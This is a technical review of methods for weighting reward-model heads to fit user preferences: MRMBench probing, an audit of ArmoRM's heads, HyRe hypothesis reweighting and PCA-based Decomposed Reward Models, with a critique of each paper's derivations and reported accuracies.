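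Even on familiar material, the quality of a head's predictions is limited by the features it receives. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduce MRMBench, which tests how much a reward model's features reveal about six qualities. They freeze the model and train a linear classifier for each quality on labelled answers. The labels for harmlessness come from a safety dataset, and the labels for the other five come from HelpSteer, which also supplied five of ArmoRM's heads. The easy version has two labels per quality, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and the hard version has three. They tested ArmoRM's backbone, among other models.

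| Quality | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Helpfulness | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 44.9% |
| Coherence | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Complexity | 90.8% | 58.4% |
| Verbosity | 79.5% | 62.9% |

The results for helpfulness and correctness are weak. With two labels, about 58% of the answers count as helpful, so a classifier that called every answer helpful would score only 8 points lower. The high complexity score is probably not impressive either. Five other reward models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if their classifiers gave every answer the same label.

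ArmoRM's heads are linear functions of these same features, so they are unlikely to do much better. The output of its "correctness" head is best read as a rough guess at how a rater would judge correctness. The problem extends beyond this backbone, since none of the reward models that Wang, Huo and colleagues tested ranked high on all six qualities.

#### An audit of the individual heads

An audit submitted to an online forum in 2026 tested each head separately by counting how often it gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. A head passed if it did so at least 65% of the time and its margins were reliably positive.

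| Test pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 800 pairs | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench, 2,985 pairs | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, 799 pairs | 18 of 19 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. The author wrongly summarised the first result as only one head predicting human judgement above chance. The pass mark was 65%, while chance is 50%, and some of the heads that failed were right about 60% of the time, which is very unlikely to be luck with 800 pairs.

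The helpfulness head scored the human-preferred answer higher on only 43% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which could happen even if the head works well. In part of the dataset, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the rest they chose the less harmful one. The less harmful answer is often a refusal, which a good helpfulness head should score lower. The audit gave only a combined figure for the two parts.

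A more serious problem is that the audit discusses heads called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", and ArmoRM has no heads with those names. At least some of the 19 scores seem to be mislabeled. The counts in the table do not depend on the labels, but the audit's conclusions about a "safety head" do, so they are unreliable.

The five HelpSteer names do match ArmoRM's list, so the results for those heads are more credible. The author picked HelpSteer2 pairs that differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of its pairs correctly and the complexity head 86%, though complexity had only 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads scored between 64% and 67%. This fits the MRMBench results fairly well, since in both the heads detect verbosity better than correctness. However, HelpSteer2 favors these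 five heads because they were trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer.

The audit also found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of the helpfulness and correctness heads, the same as between the human ratings of those attributes in HelpSteer2. As with HelpSteer2's searched weights, shifting weight between these two heads has little effect on which answer wins, even if the shift would look meaningful in a plot of the router's weights across prompts.

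#### Distances as an alternative to weights

Wang, Huo and colleagues also propose a way to identify which qualities a reward model without named heads relies on. For each quality, they group labelled answers and compute the centre of each group in feature space. They then measure a new answer's distance from each centre and treat a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies relatively close to the harmlessness centres.

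They tested the distances by training a chat model and discarding any answer too far from every centre. The trained model beat its starting point in 62.5% of comparisons, versus about 57% when they kept every answer and 54% when they discarded the same number at random. This suggests that rewards are less trustworthy for answers unlike anything in the labelled data.

The distance does not show which quality produced the reward, because it depends only on the features, while the reward also depends on the head's direction. Two reward models with the same backbone and opposite heads would have identical distances for every answer but opposite rewards.

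## Weights updated from a few labelled choices: HyRe

HyRe (hypothesis reweighting) sets its weights from a handful of labelled comparisons, whereas ArmoRM's weights depend only on the prompt. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* and published a revised version as *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2026). HyRe treats each head as a hypothesis about what the user wants and lowers its weight whenever it ranks a labelled pair wrongly. The resulting weights then apply to every later prompt from that user or task.

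### A hundred heads that differ by chance

HyRe's 100 heads are not assigned to named preference dimensions. They all train on the same preference pairs (the UltraFeedback dataset, in the main experiments), each with its own Bradley-Terry loss. Heads that share a backbone and training data tend to converge on nearly the same function, in which case updating their weights would barely change the model's output.

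Lee and colleagues prevent this with a prior network, a small network whose random parameters never change. It reads the backbone's features alongside a trainable network of the same shape, with 128 hidden units and 100 outputs. The score of head k is the sum of the two networks' outputs for that head:

r_k = prior_k + learned_k

During training, the learned part has to make up for whatever the random part gets wrong, so all 100 sums rank the training pairs in much the same way. On unfamiliar answers, the learned part cancels the random part less well, and the heads disagree because each has a different random part. A larger scale factor on the prior network makes them disagree more.

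Lee and colleagues also tried penalising heads for being similar, but in early experiments this tended to produce heads that were diverse but inaccurate. Prior networks also add little to the model's size, since the two small networks have about 550,000 parameters, or 0.03% of the backbone's 2 billion.

The heads differ because of random numbers, so a large weight on head 17 means only that head 17 fitted the labelled choices. Another training run would produce a different head 17. To find out what the weight stands for, someone would have to look at which answers that head scores highly.

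### The update

Let L_k be head k's total loss on the adaptation set. The weights are

a_k = e^(−L_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−L_j/τ)

where τ is a temperature, 1 by default. ENCORE's formula has the same form, with the entropy of a head's ratings in place of its loss. For preference data, HyRe's loss is an error count: a head gets 1 for each comparison in which it scores the rejected answer higher, and 0 otherwise. All heads start with equal weight. At τ = 1, each error divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to a head that ranked the pair correctly.

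Suppose four heads make 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors on five comparisons.

| Temperature | 0 errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 4 errors | Effective number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.8 |

The same five choices can put all the weight on one head or spread it almost evenly across the heads, depending on a number the designer picks.

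The size of the adaptation set also matters, because the formula uses the number of errors, not the error rate. If the user labels ten comparisons and the heads keep the same error rates, they make 0, 2, 4 and 8 errors. At τ = 1, the best head's weight rises to 0.87 and the effective number falls to 1.6. With twenty comparisons, the effective number is 1.1. The weights change even though the user's taste doesn't, so two users' profiles are comparable only if both users labelled the same number of pairs and the weights were computed at the same temperature.

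An error count also does not depend on the size of the margins, so a head's weight does not reflect the scale of its scores. Training all the heads with the same loss probably keeps those scales similar.

### Temperature as an assumed error rate

Lee and colleagues justify the formula as generalised Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) replace the second factor with e^(−loss), where the analyst chooses the loss. They derive this form by requiring coherence, meaning that updating on observations one at a time must give the same result as updating on all of them together. HyRe meets this requirement because its weights depend only on the total number of errors, whatever the order of the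 comparisons.

If the loss is a negative log probability, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues point out that for any other loss, nothing determines how much one unit of loss should count relative to the prior. The analyst has to choose that scale, which in HyRe is 1/τ.

It is less clear that the resulting weights are beliefs. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) prove that such weights are Bayesian beliefs only if the loss is a negative log-probability, possibly rescaled and shifted by a term that is the same for every hypothesis. Otherwise the weights are a rule for making decisions, and the temperature τ needs its own justification. Their test is to sum e^(−loss/τ) over all the data that could have occurred and check that the sum is the same for every hypothesis.

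HyRe's error count passes. A comparison has two possible labels, and each head counts one of them as an error and the other as correct, provided it doesn't score the two answers equally. The sum is therefore 1 + e^(−1/τ) for every head. Dividing by it gives the probability that the user's label contradicts the right head:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(1/τ))

HyRe's default, τ = 1, is ordinary Bayesian inference under the assumptions that one of the heads matches the user's taste and that the user's labels contradict that head 27% of the time, regardless of how close the comparison is. A temperature of 0.1 corresponds to one contradiction in about 22,000 labels, and a temperature of 5 to a rate of 45%, at which the labels are nearly random. An error rate of 35%, in line with the annotator agreement that Pitis and colleagues cite, would correspond to a temperature of about 1.6.

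On this reading, a_k is the probability that head k is the right one. A concentrated profile means that the comparisons have nearly identified that head. The user may still care about many things, because a single head can reward a blend of qualities. A spread profile means that the right head is still uncertain, either because there are few comparisons or because many heads rank the pairs alike.

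The assumption that one head is right can also reduce accuracy. With enough comparisons, nearly all the weight goes to the head with the lowest error rate, even if a mixture of heads would rank more pairs correctly.

### Error count versus log loss

Log loss is the more obvious choice for Bradley-Terry heads because it is already a negative log-probability. Lee and colleagues compared the two measures on three subsets of RewardBench with an 8B reward model. Do Not Answer contains prompts that a model should refuse, and the third subset also contains prompts it should refuse. "XSTest, should respond" contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows accuracy in per cent for different numbers of labelled examples.

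| Subset | Loss | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Error count | 58.6 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| Do Not Answer | Log loss | 58.6 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| XSTest, should respond | Error count | 82.8 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| XSTest, should respond | Log loss | 82.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Refusals | Error count | 88.9 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Refusals | Log loss | 88.9 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 |

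With a single example, log loss did at least as well, presumably because it also uses the size of each head's margin. It barely improved with more examples. Lee and colleagues attribute this to outliers, since log loss has no upper limit.

Suppose head A scores the chosen answer 3 points higher than the rejected one in four of five pairs, but scores the rejected answer 12 points higher in the last pair. The user may have clicked the wrong button on that pair. Head B scores the rejected answer 0.1 points higher in all five pairs.

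| | Errors | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 12.2 |
| Head B | 5 | 3.7 |

Counting errors at τ = 1 gives head A about 55 times the weight of head B. Log loss gives head B nearly 4,800 times the weight of head A, although head B got every comparison wrong. One bad comparison has reduced head A's weight to almost nothing, and restoring it would take many more pairs.

Lee and colleagues describe the error count as a departure from likelihood-based updates, but both versions are Bayesian at τ = 1 by McAlinn and Takanashi's test. They differ in that log loss assumes each head's confidence is accurate, while the error count assumes every head is equally likely to err on every pair. The more cautious assumption of the error count seems sensible for heads that behave partly at random on unfamiliar answers. A higher temperature would also have reduced the effect of outliers on log loss,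 but the comparison did not include one. This matters beyond HyRe because Luo and colleagues use log loss in the same exponential formula for heads found by principal component analysis.

The advantage of error counting on Do Not Answer also depends on which examples the user labels. With ten examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.3 points for error counting and 1.7 for log loss.

### Results on RewardBench

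For the main test, Lee and colleagues attached HyRe's heads to GRM-Gemma2-2B, an existing reward model with 2 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 100 heads, uniform weights | 87.1 | 96.4 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| HyRe, 1 example | 86.5 | 92.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
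| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7 | 96.4 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| Best single head, chosen on the test set | 91.8 | 97.2 | 80.0 | 96.2 | 94.2 |
| Best weights, fitted on the test set | 93.1 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 |

The example counts are per subset. Lee and colleagues count 27 subsets, so the ten-example row uses about 270 labels and 27 separate weight profiles, while the original model used none of those labels. For this model, one example made the ensemble worse than uniform weights and five only matched the original, although Lee and colleagues say that one to five are enough to beat it. Ten examples gave a modest gain of 1.3 points, but the hard chat score was still 2.5 points below where it started.

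Reweighting helped more than the comparison with the original model suggests. Ten examples raised the uniform ensemble by 2.6 of the 6 points that the best possible weights would have added. With unlimited comparisons, the update would settle on roughly the best single head, which scores 1.3 points below the best mixture. On an 8B model, ten examples raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.0%.

HyRe did better than fitting the weights directly. In a comparison of ways to combine the same ensemble, convex optimisation on 40 examples reached 84.5%, barely above the 83.7% from a majority vote among the heads. HyRe reached 85.7% with five examples and 87.7% with 40. Forty labels are too few to fit a hundred free weights, whereas HyRe's formula has only the temperature to set.

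The choice of examples seems to matter little as long as they cover what the user will ask. Selecting the pairs on which the weighted ensemble was least certain gave 89.8% after 40 labels, against 88.8% for random pairs. With one or five labels, it was no better than random selection.

Lee and colleagues also mixed examples from a maths subset and from "XSTest, should respond". When a tenth of the examples were maths, the ensemble kept 97% of the maths gain it got from maths examples alone. They present this as robustness to lopsided data, but when a tenth of the examples were from XSTest, the ensemble kept only about 40% of the gain on XSTest. These figures fluctuate by a point or more from one mixture to the next.

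Most of these target "users" are datasets. Ten synthetic personas, such as a one-year-old boy who likes to play with his food, come closest to individual users.

#### An outside test

Shen and colleagues ran HyRe as a baseline for their own system, MiCRo, on a 3B backbone with 16 labelled pairs per attribute.

| Method | RPR | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| HyRe | 68.2% | 73.3% |
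| HyRe's update on MiCRo's heads | 89.7% | 78.8% |

HyRe gained little on RPR and lost accuracy on HelpSteer2. The test was hard for HyRe because Shen and colleagues gave every system the same number of heads, ten for RPR and five for HelpSteer2, and some attributes have few test pairs (53 for clarity). But the last row uses the same formula and number of labels, so the large difference on RPR must come from the heads. MiCRo trains its heads to specialise in different preferences, and the update works much better when a suitable head exists.

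### Do concentrated profiles gain more?

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues report the effective number of heads after 20 labelled examples for 21 subsets of RewardBench. The average is 43 out of 100. The table shows five of the subsets. Disagreement is how often a single head's choice differs from the ensemble's.

| Subset | Effective number | Largest weight | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
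| HumanEval C++ (code) | 75.8 | 0.015 | 13.6% |
| Refusals, offensive | 57.5 | 0.031 | 14.6% |
| Math-PRM | 37.9 | 0.068 | 16.2% |
| Do Not Answer | 26.1 | 0.211 | 22.5% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (manual) | 21.5 | 0.242 | 27.8% |

Lee and colleagues report that the subsets with the lowest effective numbers gained the most accuracy from reweighting. They conclude that adaptation helps most where it is most needed. The table does not list the gains, and they give no correlation, so the strength of the link is unclear.

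The link between concentration and gain may show little more than that the heads disagree on those subsets. If all the heads rank every pair alike, they make the same errors, the weights stay uniform and reweighting cannot change any decision. Disagreement makes both concentration and gain possible, so the two would tend to rise together even if concentration itself did not matter. Across the 21 subsets, the correlation between disagreement and the effective number is about −0.8. A fairer test would be whether, among subsets with similar disagreement, the more concentrated ones still gain more.

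Weight can also concentrate on a few heads by chance. If 100 heads guessed independently at random, some would make far fewer errors than others on 20 comparisons, and at τ = 1 the effective number of heads would typically drop to around 20. That is as concentrated as any profile in the table, but none of those heads would be better than another on new pairs. Showing that the favoured heads suit the user therefore requires measuring accuracy on pairs outside the adaptation set.

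The temperature experiment supports the same conclusion. With 20 examples, average accuracy was 92.9% at τ = 0.01, 93.7% at the default τ = 1 and 92.9% at τ = 10. (These averages are higher than in the main results because they come from a different selection of subsets.) The lowest and highest temperatures gave the same average accuracy with very different weights. At the lowest, only the heads tied for the fewest errors have any weight, and at the highest, the weights are much closer to uniform.

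The number of heads made a larger difference, mostly before any adaptation. With uniform weights, increasing the number of heads from 5 to 100 raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.4%. Adapting the weights to 20 examples added about 1.0 point with 5 heads and 1.3 points with 100. The additional heads therefore helped mainly by averaging out errors, and only a little by giving the update more hypotheses to weight.

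### When reweighting has no effect

Lee and colleagues also tested HyRe on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data come from different sources than the training data. Reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2% on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, but it made no difference on four other WILDS datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Uniform weights | HyRe |
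|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife photos | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The scores are not comparable between rows because each dataset has its own measure. Lee and colleagues suggest that HyRe works when people disagree about what is good and fails when the data themselves change. That doesn't explain Camelyon17, where the images change but preferences don't. More specifically, they suggest that the heads may behave on these datasets much as they do on the training data, or that the right behaviour lies outside what the heads can express. Measuring the best single head on each dataset would help to tell these explanations apart. That head would not beat the uniform ensemble in either case, but it would differ from the other heads only in the second.

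Both limits follow from the formula. If all the heads are identical, every set of weights gives the same scores. Prior networks make this unlikely, but Lee and colleagues offer no guarantee against it. If every head scores the wrong answer higher on some pair, every weighted average does too, because the weights are never negative. For example, if all 100 heads favour long answers, a user who prefers short ones can't correct this by labelling more comparisons.

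Non-negative weights also discard the information in heads that are consistently wrong. On the maths subset, the accuracies of the best and worst heads were 97 points apart, so the worst head was wrong on nearly every pair. A negative weight would have made it a very accurate predictor. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino) allows negative weights when combining generative and reward models, and uses a small calibration set to learn which signals to trust, ignore or invert.

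## Heads found by principal component analysis: Decomposed Reward Models

HyRe's heads differ because of random numbers, so one of them will suit a particular user only by luck. Luo and colleagues look for more useful differences in the data. Their system, Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), finds the main ways preferred and rejected answers differ and turns each into a head. It then weights the heads from a few labelled comparisons, using an exponential update like HyRe's. The heads need no training and no ratings of named attributes. The system does well in most tests, although the mathematical argument for it is unsound.

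### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a backbone has only two features, one for an answer's length and one for its clarity. For four pairs of answers, the table shows the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's.

| | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | +4 | +1 |
| Pair 2 | −4 | +1 |
| Pair 3 | +2 | +2 |
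| Pair 4 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 10 | 0.25 |

PCA first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean. It then finds the direction with the largest variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here that direction is length, which accounts for 10 of the total variance of 10.25. The second component is the direction with the most variance at right angles to the first, which here is clarity. In real data, a component is usually a blend of many features.

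The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The matrix stretches or shrinks an eigenvector without turning it, and the scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is the variance along that direction. There is one component per feature, so Gemma-2B has 2,048. A weighted sum of all the components can reproduce any linear reward head on the same backbone.

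In the example, a head that follows the first component gets only two of the four pairs right, while one that follows the second gets all four. PCA orders directions by how much the answers differ along them, and a large difference may be unrelated to which answer people prefer.

### From components to heads

Luo and colleagues use about 550,000 preference pairs, including human choices from HH-RLHF and GPT-labelled ones from UltraFeedback. They run both answers in each pair through a frozen backbone and subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. They then apply PCA to these differences, and each principal component becomes the direction of a head.

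PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, because the data have the same variance along a direction and its reverse. A component related to humour could therefore reward jokes or penalise them. The system uses every component in both directions, so the 100 heads in the main experiments are 50 components and their reverses.

If a head has weight a₊ and its reverse has weight a₋, the two act like a single head with weight a₊ − a₋, which can be negative. Decomposed Reward Models can therefore reverse a head that is consistently wrong, which HyRe cannot do because its weights are non-negative. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) simulated users with opposing tastes and fitted models with different numbers of shared directions. With one direction, accuracy was 50.9% with non-negative weights and 89.0% with signed weights.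 With two directions, non-negative weights reached 88.8%, because the second direction can serve as the reverse of the first.

Reversed heads also mean that DRMs have no default preference. If all 100 weights are equal, each head cancels its reverse and every answer scores zero. HyRe's ensemble, in contrast, ranks answers reasonably well before the user provides any labels.

PCA took less than a minute on CPUs, while training a reward model on an 8B backbone took one to two hours on a GPU. A version of PCA that processes the data in batches took about 19 minutes on ten million pairs. The PCA times don't include running the backbone on every answer, which has to happen first.

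### Does preference learning lead to principal components?

Luo and colleagues justify the use of PCA with a derivation. Let z be the feature difference for a pair and w a head's direction. Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on long w maximises

average of ln σ(w · z) − λ|w|²

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, the slope with respect to w is zero:

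average of (1 − σ(w · z)) z − 2λw = 0

For small margins, they replace 1 − σ(u) with ½ + cu, where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. They also assume that the differences are centred, so the ½ term averages out. With S for the covariance matrix, this leaves

c S w = 2λw

This looks like the equation for an eigenvector of S. The paper concludes that the learned direction aligns with a principal component "under certain conditions" and describes the link as approximate.

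Working out c shows that these conditions never occur. The expansion of ln σ(u) is

ln σ(u) = −ln 2 + u/2 − u²/8 + …

and its slope is ½ − u/4, so c is −¼. The equation then becomes S w = −8λw, which requires a direction with negative variance. Variances cannot be negative and λ is positive, so the only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every answer the same score.

The problem comes from centring, which removes the information that a head needs, and not from the approximation. In the example, the centred clarity differences are −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, so the head that ranked every pair correctly now ranks half of them incorrectly. More generally, because the log loss is a convex function of the margin, the average loss is at least ln 2 if the margins average zero. A model would get the same loss by giving both answers a 50% probability every time.

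Luo and colleagues also state the problem with w fixed at length 1, which rules out the zero solution. On centred data, the expansion then reduces the objective to −ln 2 minus one eighth of the variance along w. Training would therefore favour the direction with the least variance, the last principal component, not the first.

Without centring, the equation has a useful solution. If m is the mean difference, I the identity matrix and S the average of z zᵀ (now measured from zero, not from the mean), then

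w = 2 (S + 8λI)⁻¹ m

Along principal component k, the entry of w is proportional to M_k / (V_k + 8λ), where M_k is the component's average margin and V_k its variance. If two components have the same average margin, the one with more variance gets the smaller entry. In the example, the entry for length is zero because its average margin is zero.

#### Where the preferences come from

The labels on the 550,000 pairs have little influence on the heads. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its difference vector z into −z, which leaves z zᵀ unchanged. The labels therefore affect the components only through the mean that PCA subtracts. If that mean is small relative to the spread of the differences, random labels would produce nearly the same heads. Shuffling the labels and running PCA again would be an easy test.

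The components are better described as the main differences between two answers to a prompt, as the backbone represents them. A particular user's preferences enter later, through the adaptation set. The log losses of a head and its reverse differ by exactly the margin, so the ratio of their weights is e^M, where M is the head's average margin on the adaptation set. When margins are small, the net weight of each component is roughly proportional to M. The combined head then points approximately along the mean difference of the user's examples, restricted to the 50 components.

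This suggests a simple baseline, missing from the experiments, that uses the mean difference of the five or fifteen examples as a head, without any components. PCA may still help, because a mean from five examples is noisy and limiting it to 50 directions discards much of the noise. Statisticians use PCA before a regression for the same reason. It works when the outcome depends mostly on the leading components, which would have to be tested for preferences.

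### Accuracy after five or fifteen examples

Luo and colleagues tested DRMs on two open reward models, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM. They used five categories from RPR: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. They set separate weights for each category using five labelled examples, and for each of RewardBench's four sections using fifteen. The table gives overall accuracy as a percentage.

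| Backbone and benchmark | Single trained head | HyRe-style heads | Random heads, uniform | Random heads, Gaussian | DRMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 71.4 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 73.3 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B, RPR | 84.4 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama3-8B, RewardBench | 87.1 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |

DRMs scored highest in every row. With the smaller backbone, they beat the single head on RPR by 18.6 points. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 441 pairs, so DRMs ranked about 82 more pairs correctly. Accuracy improved most for humour, from 69.0% to 97.5%, and user-friendliness, from 50.6% to 78.9%. For scientific rigour, it rose only from 88.1% to 90.7%.

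Most of the smaller backbone's gain on RewardBench came from hard chat, which rose from 46.7% to 65.0%, and reasoning, which rose from 75.9% to 87.2%. The single head did worse than chance on hard chat, so reversing its choices would have given 53.3%. This backbone also had a lot of room for improvement, since the 2B reward model that Lee and colleagues used for HyRe scored 88.4% before adaptation.

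The larger backbone gained only 1.4 points on RewardBench, about the same as the standard deviation across adaptation sets (1.2 points). Hard chat improved by 7.1 points, while the other three sections fell slightly.

#### Comparison with HyRe

The HyRe-style heads use a prior network, as HyRe does. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.000 over 20 random adaptation sets on every test, so the choice of examples made no measurable difference. This would happen if the heads were nearly identical, and Luo and colleagues suggest that they lack diversity.

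The heads that Lee and colleagues trained disagreed far more often. The comparison therefore shows that DRMs beat an ensemble whose heads failed to diverge, but it gives little evidence of how DRMs compare with HyRe when HyRe's heads do differ.

#### What random heads achieve

DRMs use labelled examples from each category and the single head does not, so comparing the two mixes the effect of those examples with the effect of choosing heads by PCA. Comparing DRMs with random heads separates these effects, because random heads point in arbitrary directions in feature space but get their weights from the same examples by the same formula.

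With the smaller backbone, the better set of random heads scored 84.8% on RPR, achieving 72% of DRMs' gain over the single head, and it achieved about two thirds of the gain on RewardBench. Much of the improvement therefore came from having labels and a varied set of directions, and PCA added the rest. With the larger backbone, random heads achieved about a third of the gain on RPR and none on RewardBench, so PCA contributed more.

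Random heads probably perform this well because their scores mostly reflect a random blend of the same leading principal components that DRMs use separately. A random direction contains a little of every component, but answers differ most along the leading ones, so those dominate its scores.

The 72% figure is uncertain. With Gaussian instead of uniform random heads, the share of the gain on the smaller backbone would be 31%. The two kinds of head differ only in the distribution their entries are drawn from, and all the heads are then scaled to length 1. With 2,048 entries centred on zero, both give practically the same spread of directions. Yet their scores on RPR differ by 7.7 points on the smaller backbone, and by 5.2 points in the opposite direction on the larger one.

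Either the uniform entries were not centred on zero, or the results depend heavily on which random heads were drawn. The reported standard deviations describe variation between adaptation sets, so they may not include variation between draws. *Worse than Random* (2026), a study of methods for selecting features without labels, treats the random baseline as a distribution over many independent draws. The same approach here would mean drawing many sets of random heads and checking how often a set matches DRMs.

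The random heads may also have been at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues mention reversed copies only for DRMs. If the random heads had none, equal weights on all 100 would add up to an arbitrary preference instead of cancelling out, and the examples would have to overcome it. Using 50 random directions and their reverses would be a fairer comparison.

The "users" here are categories of pairs, as in most of the HyRe tests, and real people may be harder to adapt to. Eldagla and colleagues, who used a different method to learn the directions, found no reliable gain from individual weights beyond a direction shared by everyone on two datasets of choices by real users.

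### The best of 100 heads

To show that different heads capture different preferences, Luo and colleagues measured the accuracy of each of the top 100 heads separately, without adaptation, and reported the best one for each category. They chose the best head on the same pairs they used to report its accuracy, so some of its lead could be due to chance.

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of many candidates should be compared with the best of equally many random guessers, and they give a formula for the best guesser's expected accuracy. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right, the probability that the best of 100 gets at most k right is F(k)^100. On 84 pairs, the best of 100 guessers has an expected accuracy of about 64%, although each guesser averages 50%.

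The last column of the table applies this to the smaller backbone's results. The pair counts for the RPR categories are those that match the reported accuracies.

| Category | Pairs | Single trained head | Best of 100 heads | Best of 100 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 89 | 50.6% | 79.8% | 63% |
| Storytelling | 80 | 66.2% | 82.5% | 64% |
| Linguistic creativity | 104 | 81.7% | 88.5% | 62% |
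| Scientific rigour | 84 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 64% |
| Humour | 84 | 69.0% | 96.4% | 64% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 456 | 46.7% | 66.0% | 56% |
| RewardBench, safety | 740 | 75.9% | 74.5% | 55% |

The best heads score well above the best guessers in every row, so luck alone can't explain their scores. The humour result is the most striking, with 81 of 84 pairs correct. The comparison with the single trained head favours the best heads, because each is picked from a hundred, but the best head still only ties with the trained head on scientific rigour and scores below it on safety.

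Beating random guessers is also a weak test, because random directions on this backbone do far better than guessing on some categories. After reweighting, they reached 90.7% on humour. A comparison with the best of 100 random heads would be more informative, because it would show whether PCA finds specialised heads that random directions miss.

#### Is there a humour head?

Head 9 had the highest accuracy on humour and tied with head 26 for the highest on user-friendliness. Head 12 was best on both storytelling and creativity. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads are interpretable. But a head can separate funny answers from serious ones in many ways, such as by responding to informal language or exclamation marks. The researchers did not examine the heads individually, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

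Other results suggest that most of these preferences don't correspond to a single component. On four of the five RPR categories, the weighted combination of heads beat the best single head, even though its weights came from only five examples and the best head was chosen on the full test set. On the fifth, user-friendliness, the best single head did slightly better. For creativity, the combination scored 95.3% and the best head, head 12, scored 88.5%, so head 12 alone misses a good part of what predicts creativity in this test.

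#### Why the first head does so well

The head with the largest variance, head 0, has the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks with both backbones. With the smaller backbone, it scores 73.5% on RewardBench, compared with 73.3% for the trained head. Luo and colleagues say this is expected because the direction with the most variance is the most informative. Sun and van der Schaar describe the first head as aligned with the majority preference.

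Head 0's accuracy more likely comes from the backbones' earlier training as reward models than from large variance alone, which the length example shows is not enough. Bradley-Terry training separates preferred answers from rejected ones along the reward direction, so that direction may well have the most variance. Head 0 would then be close to the backbone's original reward head. Measuring the angle between the two directions would show whether it is.

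### Results with an ordinary language model

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a harder test, gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model with 9 billion parameters that never had reward training. Their results do not support their claim that DRMs beat the single trained head by 7.8% on RewardBench and 26% on RPR with this model.

| Benchmark | Single trained head | Random heads | DRMs | DRMs' gain over single head | DRMs' gain over random heads |
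|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| RPR | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% | 6.7% | 26% |

The gains in the last two columns are relative, so 83.0 is 9.4% more than 75.9. Both gains stated in the text match the comparison with random heads, not the one with the single head, which the text gives as the baseline. On RewardBench, the gain over the single head is somewhat larger than the stated figure. On RPR, it is only about a quarter of the stated figure and amounts to 5 points.

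The correction weakens the headline claim, but the same table contains some of the best evidence for PCA. On RPR, random heads scored 11.6 points below the single head and 16.6 points below DRMs. This fits the idea that reward training makes even random directions useful, because much of the variation in a reward model's features relates to answer quality. An ordinary chat model's features also vary with many other things, so the choice of directions matters more there. However, the comparison includes only uniform random heads, which were the weaker kind on the Llama backbone.

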